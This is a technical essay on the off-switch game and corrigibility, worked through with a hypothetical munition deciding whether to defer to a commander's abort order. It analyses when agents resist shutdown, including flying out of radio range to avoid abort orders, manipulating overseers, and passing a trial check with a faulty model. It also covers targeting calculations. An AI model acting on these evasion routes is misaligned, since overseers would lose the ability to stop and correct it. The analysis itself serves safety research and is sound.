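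When U is normally distributed, a standard identity gives E(πU) = μE(π) + σ²E(π′). If μ is positive, the machine's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this from E(πU) leaves σ²E(π′) minus μ times the probability that she stops the action. A negative μ gives the same formula, with switching off as the alternative.

With the error curve above, E(π′) equals the average of π(1 − π), divided by β. The incentive therefore shrinks when β is large. It also shrinks when her answer is nearly certain, with π close to 0 or 1, because the machine learns little from an answer it can predict. If the average slope is negative, meaning that on the whole she is more likely to permit worse actions, waiting can never be the best choice.

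In the radar strike, suppose the munition's best estimate is μ = 10, with σ = 10 and β = 2. On these figures, the commander would override it about 17 per cent of the time, so the expected loss from waiting is about 1.73. The expected gain is about 2.41. Δ is therefore about 0.68, and the munition waits.

### How much uncertainty is enough

Theorem 2 gives a formula for Δ, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine will wait still has to calculate two averages. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a much simpler test. With a normal belief and the same error curve, the agent waits if and only if

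|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

and it is indifferent when the two sides are equal.

Their proof begins with the case in which μ is positive, so the machine's alternative to waiting is to act. Δ is then the average of −U/(exp(U/β) + 1). They take out a factor of exp(−U/2β) and multiply the bell curve by it, which gives another bell curve of the same width, moved down by σ²/(2β) and scaled by a positive number. The rest of the expression has opposite values at U and −U, so it averages to zero if the new curve is centred at zero. The new centre is μ − σ²/(2β). If that is above zero, Δ is negative and the machine acts, and if it is below zero, Δ is positive and the machine waits.

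Agrawal and colleagues also prove a symmetry that covers the case of a negative μ. An agent with a best estimate of −10 has the same incentive to wait as an agent with the same σ and a best estimate of 10. The only difference is that when the agent that expects −10 doesn't wait, it switches itself off instead of acting.

The table applies the two papers' formulas to a military case, which neither paper works through. It compares three munitions that assign the strike the same expected value, 10, and differ only in how uncertain they are about it. It shows how each one behaves with an error-free commander and with one whose β is 2.

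| σ | Chance that the strike does harm | Δ, error-free commander | Highest μ at which it waits, β = 2 | Δ, β = 2 | Its move, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 | 25 | 0.68 | Waits |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.042 | 6.25 | −0.10 | Strikes |
| 2 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0000001 | 1 | −0.09 | Strikes |

With the error-free commander, all three munitions wait, as Theorem 1 requires, although at σ = 2 the incentive to wait is only one ten-millionth of a unit. With the fallible commander, the munition with σ = 10 waits but the other two do not, even though she would wrongly abort a strike worth 10 only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

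The result arises because she often errs when a strike's value is near zero, and the munition, which does not know that this strike is worth 10, gives such values some probability. At σ = 2, it puts the chance of an abort order at about 1 per cent and expects practically all such orders to be mistakes. At σ = 5, it puts the chance at about 5 per cent and expects roughly 70 per cent of the orders to be mistakes. At σ = 10, it puts the chance at about 17 per cent and expects a quarter of them to be mistakes.

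The threshold depends on σ squared, so halving σ cuts it to a quarter, and deference disappears quickly as a machine becomes more confident. With μ = 10 and β = 2, the munition stops waiting once σ falls below about 6.3, when it still puts the chance that the strike will do harm at nearly 6 per cent. A commander who makes fewer errors can offset this confidence, but at σ = 2 she would need a β of 0.2 or less, which means judging a strike worth 1 as reliably as she now judges a strike worth 10.

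In this calculation, β is the munition's estimate of its commander's error, not her actual error. If the munition overestimates her error, it will override her when it should not, even if σ and μ are exactly right.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Hadfield-Menell that this kind of calculated deference made him nervous, because a machine might be wrong about what he wants or how his actions relate to his preferences, and some mistakes can't be undone. He would prefer a machine that stopped even when it thought stopping was a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that, within the model, calculated deference earns more utility than plain obedience, which is guaranteed to fall short of the best policy if the person makes mistakes. For example, if the owner of a self-driving car has been thinking about something else, she may well make worse driving decisions than the car would while she works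 out what is happening on the road. His argument holds if the machine's model of the person is right, but Filan was worried about a machine whose model is wrong.

### Beliefs that do not follow a bell curve

The threshold is exact only for a normal belief and one particular pattern of errors. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues objected in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that these assumptions are often not natural. The radar strike supports their objection, because a realistic belief about it would probably have two peaks, one for a radar in the open and one for a radar in the village, with little in between.

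They replaced the error curve with a human who decides correctly with some probability and otherwise does the exact opposite of what is good for her. That probability may differ between good and bad actions. An agent that would otherwise act does better to wait if the harm she would rightly prevent is greater than the benefit she would wrongly give up, with each weighted by its probability.

Suppose the munition assigns a 98 per cent probability to the strike being worth 10 and a 2 per cent probability to its being worth −30, and the commander decides wrongly one time in ten. Waiting would avoid an expected harm of 0.02 × 0.9 × 30 = 0.54 but lose an expected benefit of 0.98 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.98, so the munition strikes. If she is wrong only one time in twenty, the harm avoided is 0.57 and the benefit lost is 0.49, so it waits. The outcome still depends on the balance between the machine's uncertainty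 and the human's errors, so that part of the original result does not need the bell curve.

The version by Wängberg and colleagues uses the average benefit of all good actions and the average harm of all bad ones, which is accurate only if the human's chance of error doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If a commander errs mainly when little is at stake, their formula would overstate the loss from her errors and predict too little deference.

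### What extra uncertainty costs

If uncertainty makes a machine defer, a designer might want to make it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with a modified version of the game. A designer builds one machine for many customers, whose values of U follow a normal distribution. The machine receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The designer can make it more uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

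The machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule gives for the true level of noise. Uncertainty above that level further strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the value of the system, and the loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from. A machine that has no idea what its customer wants cannot choose a sensible action to propose, and permission to carry out a poor proposal is worth little. A munition with one possible target can at least request approval for that target, but one with fifty possible targets and too much uncertainty about its brief may request approval for the wrong one.

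Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent a machine's real uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In the radar strike, overconfidence loses more. Suppose the evidence justifies σ = 10, but the designers build the munition with σ = 2. It strikes at once, does harm 16 per cent of the time, and gives up the 0.68 it would have gained by waiting for the commander with β = 2. If the designers make the opposite mistake, the munition waits when it should have struck and loses only about 0.09. That comparison covers a single mission with one possible action, so it leaves out the loss that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found when a machine has many options.

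### One round and one source of information

The game lasts for one round, in which the machine makes a single choice based on its belief and learns nothing afterwards that it could use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated play and the effects of errors in the machine's own model for later work. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that in a version with many rounds, which he studied with Smitha Milli, the machine becomes less uncertain about the objective over time, so it behaves differently later than it did early on. If μ and β stay the same while σ shrinks, a machine that began by waiting will eventually cross the threshold and act.

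The game also has only one human and one machine, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the human could represent all of humanity and the machine all AI systems. Adding a second machine can change the result, because Agrawal and colleagues show that machines that would each wait for the human when acting alone may not wait when they act together.

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a further condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and sufficiently rational human decisions. If the munition could learn the same thing another way, such as by flying over the village and looking, it might do better to disable its off switch, look, and then decide for itself whether to strike.

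## What a fixed mission objective does to the incentive to defer

In the off-switch game, a munition that is certain of a strike's value gains nothing by waiting for its commander, and does worse by waiting if she might stop the strike. An officer who asks for a fixed objective may want something less extreme, such as a munition that keeps to its target after losing radio contact. Whether that munition would still defer depends on what its designers have fixed.

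### Four meanings of "fixed"

Designers who fix a munition's objective could be doing any of four things, alone or in combination:

- They could make the munition certain of its goal. It then knows exactly how much the commander values a destroyed radar and an unharmed village, but it may not know where the radar is now.
- They could make it certain of the value of this particular strike. That requires certainty about the goal, about the target and its surroundings, and about the munition's own competence, including whether it has identified the radar correctly.
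- They could make it treat later orders as no evidence. It may still doubt that the strike is good, but an abort order does not add to the doubt.
- They could write abort rules into the goal, so that stopping when ordered becomes part of what the munition is trying to do.

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper applies only when the munition is certain of the strike's value. No published paper works through the other cases for a weapon. The figures below come from calculating Δ, the incentive to defer, for the radar strike.

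### A known goal and a hidden fact

Suppose the munition has the commander's exact utility function, in which destroying the radar is worth 10 in the open and −100 in the village. The munition puts the probability that the crew has towed the radar into the village at 5 per cent. Only the commander can see whether they have.

Striking at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If the munition waits, the commander permits the good strike and stops the harmful one, so waiting has an expected value of 9.5 and Δ, the difference, is 5. With a 1 per cent chance of hidden harm, Δ is 1, and with no chance of it, Δ is zero. The munition is certain of its goal in all three cases, so any incentive to defer comes from the possibility that the commander knows a fact it lacks.

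Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a general version of this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where both players know the payoffs but each sees only part of the situation. The pair can do as well as possible with a machine that always waits if the machine's observations add nothing to the human's, and with one that never waits if the human's observations add nothing to the machine's. So a munition with a fully known goal should defer to a commander who sees everything it sees and has also heard about the ceasefire. When each has information the other lacks, the machine may avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

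Doubt about the munition's competence has the same effect as doubt about the village. The munition might have a clear view of the valley but run image software that mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle in 2 per cent of cases. If hitting the lorry is worth −100 and the commander's staff would recognise it in the transmitted picture, Δ is 2. Corollary 1 would apply to the munition only if designers removed this doubt and every other doubt the commander could resolve.

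### False aborts, delay and lost links

The commander in these examples never stops a good strike. In practice she might misread a report, or the enemy might forge an order. Let f be the share of good strikes that a false abort would stop, p the chance of hidden harm, and c the cost of the delay. Then

Δ − c = 100p − 10(1 − p)f − c

as long as the munition would otherwise strike. The harm that she prevents has to exceed the value of the good strikes lost to false aborts plus the cost of the delay.

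| Chance of hidden harm | Value of striking at once | Value of waiting | Δ | False-abort rate at which waiting stops paying | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 53% | 37 minutes |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 | 10% | 5 minutes |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | None |

The values of waiting and of Δ in the table assume no false aborts and no delay. With a 5 per cent chance of hidden harm, waiting is better than striking even if false aborts would stop half of all good strikes, because a harmful strike loses ten times as much as a good one gains. About 90 per cent of abort orders would then be false. If the munition's estimated chance of harm is zero, any false aborts make waiting worse than striking.

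The last column adds a penalty for delay, again with no false aborts. The radar's crew are assumed to have a 2 per cent chance of driving away in each minute that the munition waits, and an attack on the empty site is worth nothing. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if human feedback carries no penalty. In this example, the munition still defers despite the penalty for delay, but it waits only for a limited time.

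When jamming may have cut the link, the incentive to wait depends on how the munition responds to silence. If it treats silence as an order to stop, a dead link has the same effect as a false abort. With a 5 per cent chance of hidden harm, waiting is then better than striking immediately if the link has at least a 47 per cent chance of working. With a 1 per cent chance of harm, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. If the munition instead treats silence as permission, the only disadvantage of waiting is the delay, because at worst it strikes later on the same information. However, an enemy with a jammer can then prevent the commander from calling off the strike.

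If the link has no chance of working, the munition cannot defer, so it acts on its own estimate and strikes if the chance of hidden harm is below about 9 per cent. This differs from the flight behind the ridge, where the munition itself breaks a working link. A munition with a positive Δ has a reason to stay within radio range, and would accept a detour that lowers its expected utility by up to Δ. Testers could look for that behaviour in simulation.

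### An objective that goes out of date

Army doctrine allows a commander to revise her intent during an operation. A munition may be certain at launch that she wants the radar destroyed, but if there is a 1 per cent chance in each hour that events change her mind, the chance that the objective is out of date is 1 per cent after one hour and 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent, after five. If an unwanted strike is worth −100, Δ rises from zero at launch to 4.9 after five hours, and waiting is then the better choice unless false aborts stop more than about 52 per cent of good strikes.

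After about nine and a half hours, the chance that the commander's intent has changed reaches 9 per cent, and a strike has a negative expected value. A munition that allowed for such changes would then abandon the attack even without a communications link. The Pentagon's requirement that weapons complete engagements within an intended period could serve the same purpose, though a time limit takes effect all at once, while the doubt grows gradually.

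While the link works, the munition can use silence as evidence that the commander hasn't changed her mind, because she would probably have called if she had. Silence is no longer evidence of this when the link is jammed. Doubt about whether she still wants the objective therefore grows fastest on long missions without communications, which are the missions that military writers want preloaded objectives for. Hadfield-Menell described the opposite trend, in which a machine that keeps observing a human becomes less uncertain as it learns more. Whether uncertainty grows or shrinks depends on whether the commander's wishes change faster than the machine can learn about them.

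Designers can exclude this doubt by setting the hourly chance of change to zero. They may do so unintentionally, by giving the planner a goal but no model of how that goal might change. Δ then stays at zero from launch to impact, and the munition has to treat every abort order as a mistake or a forgery.

### Why an order cannot change a certain belief

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's objective from her actions. The rule multiplies each objective's prior probability by the probability of her action under that objective, so an objective with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. Repeating the abort order or authenticating it more securely cannot raise that probability.

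In the radar strike example, even slight doubt about whether the commander still wants the strike can be enough for the munition to defer. Suppose an abort order arrives 95 per cent of the time when she no longer wants the strike and 1 per cent of the time when she does. The order is then 95 times as likely if the strike is unwanted.

- A munition that began with a 1 per cent doubt raises it to 49 per cent when the order arrives. The strike now has an expected value of about −44, so it stops.
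- A munition that began with a doubt of one in a million raises it to about one in 10,500. The strike is still worth almost 10, so it continues.
- A munition that began with no doubt continues, and its belief does not move.

If the munition's doubt is greater than about one in 950, it gains by waiting to see whether the order comes, and it would obey the order if it did. With any smaller doubt, it would ignore the order, just as it would in practice with no doubt at all, and so has no reason to wait. The threshold is the same for waiting and obeying because an order is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision.

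An order can be uninformative even to a munition that is uncertain about the strike. Designers who fear forgery might program it to treat an abort order as equally likely whether or not the commander wants the strike. If its doubt that the commander wants the strike was 5 per cent before the order, it is still 5 per cent afterwards, and the munition attacks. A machine whose human decides by rolling dice is in the same position. Authentication works better, because it makes false orders rarer and genuine ones more informative. If false aborts fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a doubt of one in 9,500 would be enough for the munition to obey.

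### Abort rules as a separate source of obedience

An abort rule can make a munition stop even when it is certain that the strike is good. Its goal might be to destroy the radar unless an authenticated abort order arrives, and to break off the attack if one does. The munition then obeys because stopping is part of its goal, whatever it believes about the commander's reasons.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes such obligations in a form that suits a weapon. It replaces the shutdown button with any request to shut down. The agent's duties, including not trying to prevent such requests, apply in specified circumstances, because different situations may call for different behaviour. For the munition, designers might specify any authenticated order from its own brigade that arrives before the last seconds of the dive, when breaking off could drop the warhead on the village.

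The duty not to prevent requests matters because a planner can follow a rule about responding to orders and still avoid receiving them. If the munition earns 10 for destroying the radar and nothing for an obedient stop, it gains by flying behind the ridge to avoid the order. The agents that Soares and colleagues examined gained in a similar way by influencing their shutdown buttons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes this incentive in an assistance game where the robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and asks for a design that does neither. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by contrast, accepts that an agent might encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A munition that prompts the commander to abort by reporting houses near the radar would be doing what she needs.

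Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and considers making shutdown an AI's primary goal. Any other task would be secondary, or something the AI did in exchange for people's promise to switch it off. An AI clever enough to escape control would then use its cleverness to shut itself down, much as a safety valve opens when pressure gets too high. A munition built this way might ditch in a field instead of attacking, in which case the mission would fail but the commander would not lose control of the munition.

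Rules of this kind depend on the munition recognising the event that triggers them. If its software rejects one genuine abort order in ten as a forgery, and the chance of hidden harm is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 per mission. That is a tenth of the expected harm the rule was meant to prevent. The error rate may also depend on the munition's choices. A planner rewarded for finishing the mission has no incentive to turn its antenna towards a weak signal that might be an order to stop.

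A munition that treats messages as evidence can respond to an order too garbled to authenticate. If the fragment it receives is five times as likely when the commander is trying to stop the strike, a 5 per cent doubt rises to about 21 per cent, which is enough to make it stop. A munition that stops only on a valid order would ignore the fragment. But this rule works better when the munition is wrongly certain that the commander wants the strike, because a valid order would still stop it, while no message could change its estimate. The two methods fail in different conditions, so a designer has good reason to use both.

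*The Veto Variable* points out that an agent whose goal is to obey every valid order also inherits the errors of the people it obeys. If a strike has a 1 per cent chance of hidden harm and those people wrongly abort 20 per cent of good strikes, obeying every order prevents an expected loss of 1 but gives up good strikes worth about 2. An army might accept that loss because obedience protects it when the munition's estimates of these percentages are wrong.

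The theorem does not apply to a fully scripted weapon, which executes an abort command without comparing outcomes and so has no incentive to defer or resist. Such a weapon can still fail because of a software fault, a broken receiver or a condition that its designers left out. A munition that combines a scripted abort command with a route planner that maximises the chance of success is harder to classify, because the theorem applies to the planner once its model of the mission includes the possibility of an abort.

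### Clark's argument about settled objectives

In an August 2026 preprint, *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark asks how any agent with a "settled" objective would regard human control. Clark counts an agent as settled only if it expects no benefit from human intervention, either as information or as a way of catching its mistakes. An agent might be certain that it errs at a fixed rate and that its overseers catch some of the errors. Clark does not count this agent as settled, because it would still benefit from being stopped even though it would learn nothing.

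An agent that is settled in this sense discounts the value of its goal by the probability of an intervention multiplied by the expected loss if one occurs. If a munition is certain that a strike is worth 10 and expects an abort order with a probability of 2 per cent, the discount is 0.2. Clark's main claim is that an agent's expected success falls as people become more likely to intervene.

The claim assumes that the goal takes time, that the agent must keep operating until the goal is achieved, and that success does not by definition depend on people's existence and welfare. The comparison also holds fixed people's physical ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the severity of their interventions. Clark acknowledges that these conditions make the claim close to true by definition. The claim extends Corollary 1's result from a single action to goals in general.

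A discount gives an agent a reason to reduce human control only if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. In Clark's analysis, the agent compares accepting the discount with making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers or removing their control. For each response, it multiplies the amount of the discount it would recover by the chance of success, then subtracts the resources the attempt would take and the expected penalty for provoking an intervention. If no response yields a net gain, the agent still loses value to the discount but has no reason to act on it.

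The munition's detour behind the ridge can recover at most 0.2. If the detour uses fuel and time worth 0.3, the munition stays within radio range and stops when ordered, even though the order has no value under its objective. If the chance of an abort rises to 20 per cent, the discount becomes 2 and the detour is worth taking. A commander is more likely to abort when a mission has gone wrong, so obedience in routine trials would be weak evidence that the munition would obey when she needed it to.

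A benign goal does not remove the problem. A goal defined by human welfare rules out destroying the people whose welfare it measures, but it may allow an agent to manipulate the few who can override it. Clark calculates how strongly such a goal deters manipulation if it adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a harm only to the people manipulated. With about 20,000 overseers in a world of 8.1 billion people, that harm outweighs the gain from manipulation only if the gain is smaller than a few millionths of the goal's total value. The number of overseers is an assumption, and the result fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright or counts the public's loss of control as a harm to everyone. An instruction to protect the village does not by itself give the munition a reason to obey an abort order.

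Clark also suggests that trained AI systems normally have settled objectives. A machine has beliefs about its own objective only if its designers represent that objective as unknown, and Clark finds nothing in current training methods that does this. Knowing that people gave it its goal does not make a system unsure of the goal.

Clark calls this suggestion a conjecture and concedes that present evidence points against it. Training on human feedback consists largely of people catching a system's errors, which might teach the system to expect useful correction. No experiment has examined whether systems are settled about their own competence, and Clark's test on current models examined only whether they can derive the argument from its premises. Clark also discloses that panels of AI models reviewed the text 45 times, and says that this is no substitute for peer review. Readers can check the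 derivation, but the conjecture deserves little weight.

Weapon designers can act before the conjecture is resolved, because they decide how to represent a preloaded objective. An ordinary planner given a target list and a score treats both as certain unless the designers build in uncertainty about them.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to keep the incentive to defer without making the mission vague. The machine treats its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive into lava, because the objective doesn't give lava a meaningful score.

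Their method uses Bayes' rule. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given objective if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well on what she truly wants. In symbols,

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(kV)

where V is the average true value of that behaviour in the training environment, and k measures how good she is at writing objectives. Alice's training environment contains no lava. A true objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it therefore give the same V, and her written objective cannot distinguish between them. The robot should be sure about dirt and grass but unsure about lava.

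The radar munition can reason in the same way. Its staff wrote "destroy the radar" while picturing a radar on open ground. They might have meant anywhere, or only away from houses. In the open, the strike is worth 10 on both readings, so the munition can attack without asking, even under jamming. In the village, the strike is worth 10 on one reading and −100 on the other. If the munition considers the readings equally likely, striking has an expected value of −45 and asking first is worth 5. It therefore asks if it has a link and holds its fire if it doesn't.

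Such a munition would act on its own in situations its staff foresaw and defer in others, much as a lieutenant is expected to do under commander's intent. But it has to detect that a situation is new. A ceasefire does not change how the valley looks, so the munition would still treat the strike as one its staff had foreseen. It would also need to allow for changes it cannot see, such as the chance that the commander's intent changes in any given hour.

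Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, and the researchers counted how often the robot ran into it. In simple versions, where the robot had a separate signal for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava when using their method. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no signal for lava, and the method still helped. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort each square into one of the familiar terrains, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. A weapon that assigns everything it detects to a fixed list of target types could make the same mistake.

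The robot in Lavaland had no human to consult, so if it had maximised its average score, it would have gained nothing from its uncertainty about the objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues instead had it choose the route with the best worst-case score across the plausible objectives. This makes the robot avoid good surprises too, such as an unexpected pot of gold. An enemy could exploit the same caution by making a familiar radar look unfamiliar. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to handling mistaken objectives, but a munition can ask only while it has a communications link.

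Jeon and colleagues extend this approach to the abort order. In their framework, writing an objective and switching a machine off are both choices that reveal what a person wants. By switching it off, she shows that she prefers what it has done so far, followed by nothing, to what it was about to do. The machine can then treat the launch objective and the abort order as two pieces of evidence about the same wishes, rather than as conflicting instructions. It should also use that evidence in later decisions. A munition stopped on its way to a radar in one village should predict that the commander would object to a similar strike in the next, whereas a simple abort rule would only end the first attack.

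Staff could improve the evidence before launch by writing objectives for several situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate objective for each environment, treats each one as an observation, and combines them into one objective for all the environments. It found that this made the designers' work easier and improved the results. For the valley, the staff could write one objective for a radar in the open, another for a radar among houses and a third for a ceasefire.

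None of these methods can recover an objective that the machine ruled out from the start. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that a machine can consider objectives other than those a designer can write down. The munition can therefore consider objectives that its staff cannot enter into their planning software. But someone still has to choose the range of possible objectives, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work well unless that range includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. If every objective in the munition's range assigns positive value to destroying the radar, the munition can learn from an abort order how much its commander values the radar's destruction, but not that she wants the radar left alone.

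## Formal counterexamples to deference through uncertainty

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) formally modeled an agent whose range of possible objectives leaves out the true one. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an early form of the assistance game. Other researchers have since described games in which the agent's model contains no errors, yet the agent still does better by not deferring.

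### A sign error in the objective

In Carey's model, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In the radar strike, θ = 1 might mean that the village is full of people.

On each turn the human recommends an action, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to learn about θ from it. The agent assumes that she picks at random less than 1 per cent of the time and otherwise recommends the best action. This works well when the objective is correct. If she recommends the safe action, the agent infers that θ is probably 1 and takes her advice, and the average payoff is about 1.5.

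Carey then supposes a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so that the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The agent does not know that such errors are possible. The faulty formula gives the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, so the agent takes it whatever she recommends. In 5 per cent of cases, the code is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does.

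An off switch does not help. Carey lets the human order the agent to shut down after it has chosen the risky path but before any harm occurs. Under the faulty formula, a rational human would never give that order, since continuing is better for either value of θ. The agent therefore treats the order as one of her rare random choices and learns nothing about θ from it. Learning the truth about θ would only make the agent more inclined to continue, because its estimate would rise to 54.

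This agent is uncertain about its objective throughout, and it knows that the human has the missing information. But it is uncertain only about θ, and the mistake is in the formula that contains θ. Staff who preload a munition's objective could make the same mistake even if they deliberately left some terms for the commander to settle, and the munition would then ignore an abort order despite its uncertainty.

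The mistake can also be a false belief. Suppose a household robot is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may conclude that she is embarrassed by her plain taste and serve vanilla. If she insists, it may conclude that she is very embarrassed and still serve vanilla. A munition that is certain of its objective would dismiss repeated abort orders in the same way.

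The usual remedy is to let the agent consider a much wider range of models, so that the true one is more likely to be among them. Carey doubts that this can go far enough, because the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers will have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and let the agent learn the right things in unforeseen situations.

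### Carey's small verified module

Carey's alternative is to hard-code the agent to shut down whenever the human orders it to, regardless of the agent's beliefs. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. A sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

The improvement disappears if the agent can reach the risky action by a path that avoids the point where she can stop it, as the munition does when it flies behind the ridge. The faulty agent knows that its code will make it obey and that she occasionally gives orders at random, so it takes the detour, and the average payoff is negative again.

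Two adjustments to the agent's rewards also fail. If designers reward shutdown heavily, both the faulty agent and the sound one shut down, and the human gets nothing from either. Designers could instead give the agent, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if the detour slightly lowers the agent's reward. It fails if the detour slightly raises it, which could happen if the agent found another use for the switch's hardware or computing power. Carey considers a gain just as realistic as a loss.

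He concludes that an off switch should not depend on a faultless objective, prior and list of actions. He wants a shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is small and simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. Even if much of the system's other programming is wrong, the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

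Carey gives no design that meets these demands, though he thinks it quite feasible to describe one within an assistance game. But the module can provide only part of the guarantee. Engineers could verify the few lines of code that make a munition break off when its receiver accepts an abort order. The route planner and the objective determine whether the munition has an incentive to keep its receiver in range, and these are the large, error-prone parts that Carey does not want to rely on.

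### Fallible humans and obedience

Carey was responding partly to a theorem in Milli and colleagues' *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). As Carey describes it, the theorem concerns a machine that receives an order on every turn and decides whether to follow it. If the machine has correct beliefs about the human's objective, its departures from her orders never lower her expected payoff. This supports disobeying her when she makes mistakes, but only while the machine's beliefs are correct.

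Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard against incorrect models. The machine obeys every order for a fixed number of turns and then checks how well its model would have predicted those orders. It starts to use its own judgement only if the predictions were accurate, and otherwise obeys from then on.

Carey found a way for a bad model to pass this check. Suppose a munition's software records both abandoning an attack and postponing it as "turn away". During trials the commander orders it to abandon every attack, and the software correctly predicts "turn away" each time. After the trials the munition chooses "turn away" for itself, but it circles round and attacks later instead of abandoning the attack.

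Wängberg and colleagues model a human who sometimes does the opposite of what is good for her. They treat her as a perfectly rational player whose preferences are reversed at those times. Whatever benefits one player then harms the other, even though the machine still wants only what is good for her.

Because her chance of error may differ between good and bad actions, a machine may refuse to defer to someone who never makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose a strike has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20, so that striking at once has an expected value of 1. The commander stops every harmful strike, but she is so cautious that she also stops nine good ones in ten. Waiting is then worth only 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7, and the munition strikes in spite of a 30 per cent chance of doing harm. It would wait if she permitted more than about one good strike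 in seven. (The condition that the paper prints for this comparison can never hold, because of a slip in the algebra, but the expected values in its proof give the right answer.)

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. With only two options, though, any mistake means choosing the worse one, so this model describes her errors without implying that she wants to fail. They also object that the machine in that model never learns her preferences, which it does in their own model.

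In their model, the human first sends a message containing her choices between pairs of options. In the running example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate her whole taste curve and how uncertain the estimate is at each point. It then proposes a new recipe, and can cook it, leave it or ask her. She is fallible because she has trouble telling similar options apart.

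Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot certain of a fallible human's utility never does best by deferring to her. An uncertain robot may or may not defer, depending on how large its uncertainty is compared with her errors. The same result holds if she errs because she cannot distinguish options of similar value, rather than because her choices include random error. If each exchange also reduces the payoff, a robot without uncertainty never defers even to a human who makes no mistakes, because deferring and acting would otherwise be equally good.

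Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a randomly generated utility function from 30 error-prone choices. One version kept only its single best estimate of the function and never deferred. The other three used different approximations of the full probability distribution, and all sometimes deferred, about equally often. The single-estimate version was built without uncertainty, so its behaviour illustrates the theorem but does not independently test it. The result applies to any system that discards its uncertainty before it decides. They liken this version to a neural network, but the comparison holds only for networks whose designers have not given them a measure of uncertainty.

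The message resembles a preloaded objective because the human sends it before the robot acts. For example, a commander's staff could choose the strike they prefer from each of 30 hypothetical pairs before launch, and the munition could infer an objective from their choices. The munition might still consult the commander if it kept all the objectives that fit those choices, but it would have no reason to consult her if its software kept only the best-fitting one, however few choices the staff had made.

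### An assistant that should not defer

The humans in these models know the value of the action, or could know it if they made no mistakes. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption. In their File Deletion Game, the human and her AI assistant always receive the same payoff, both are perfectly rational, and each knows one fact that the other doesn't.

The human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of zero.

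| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. She doesn't know which kind of code it has, so on version 1.0 she expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects an average payoff of 2 and agrees. The expected payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

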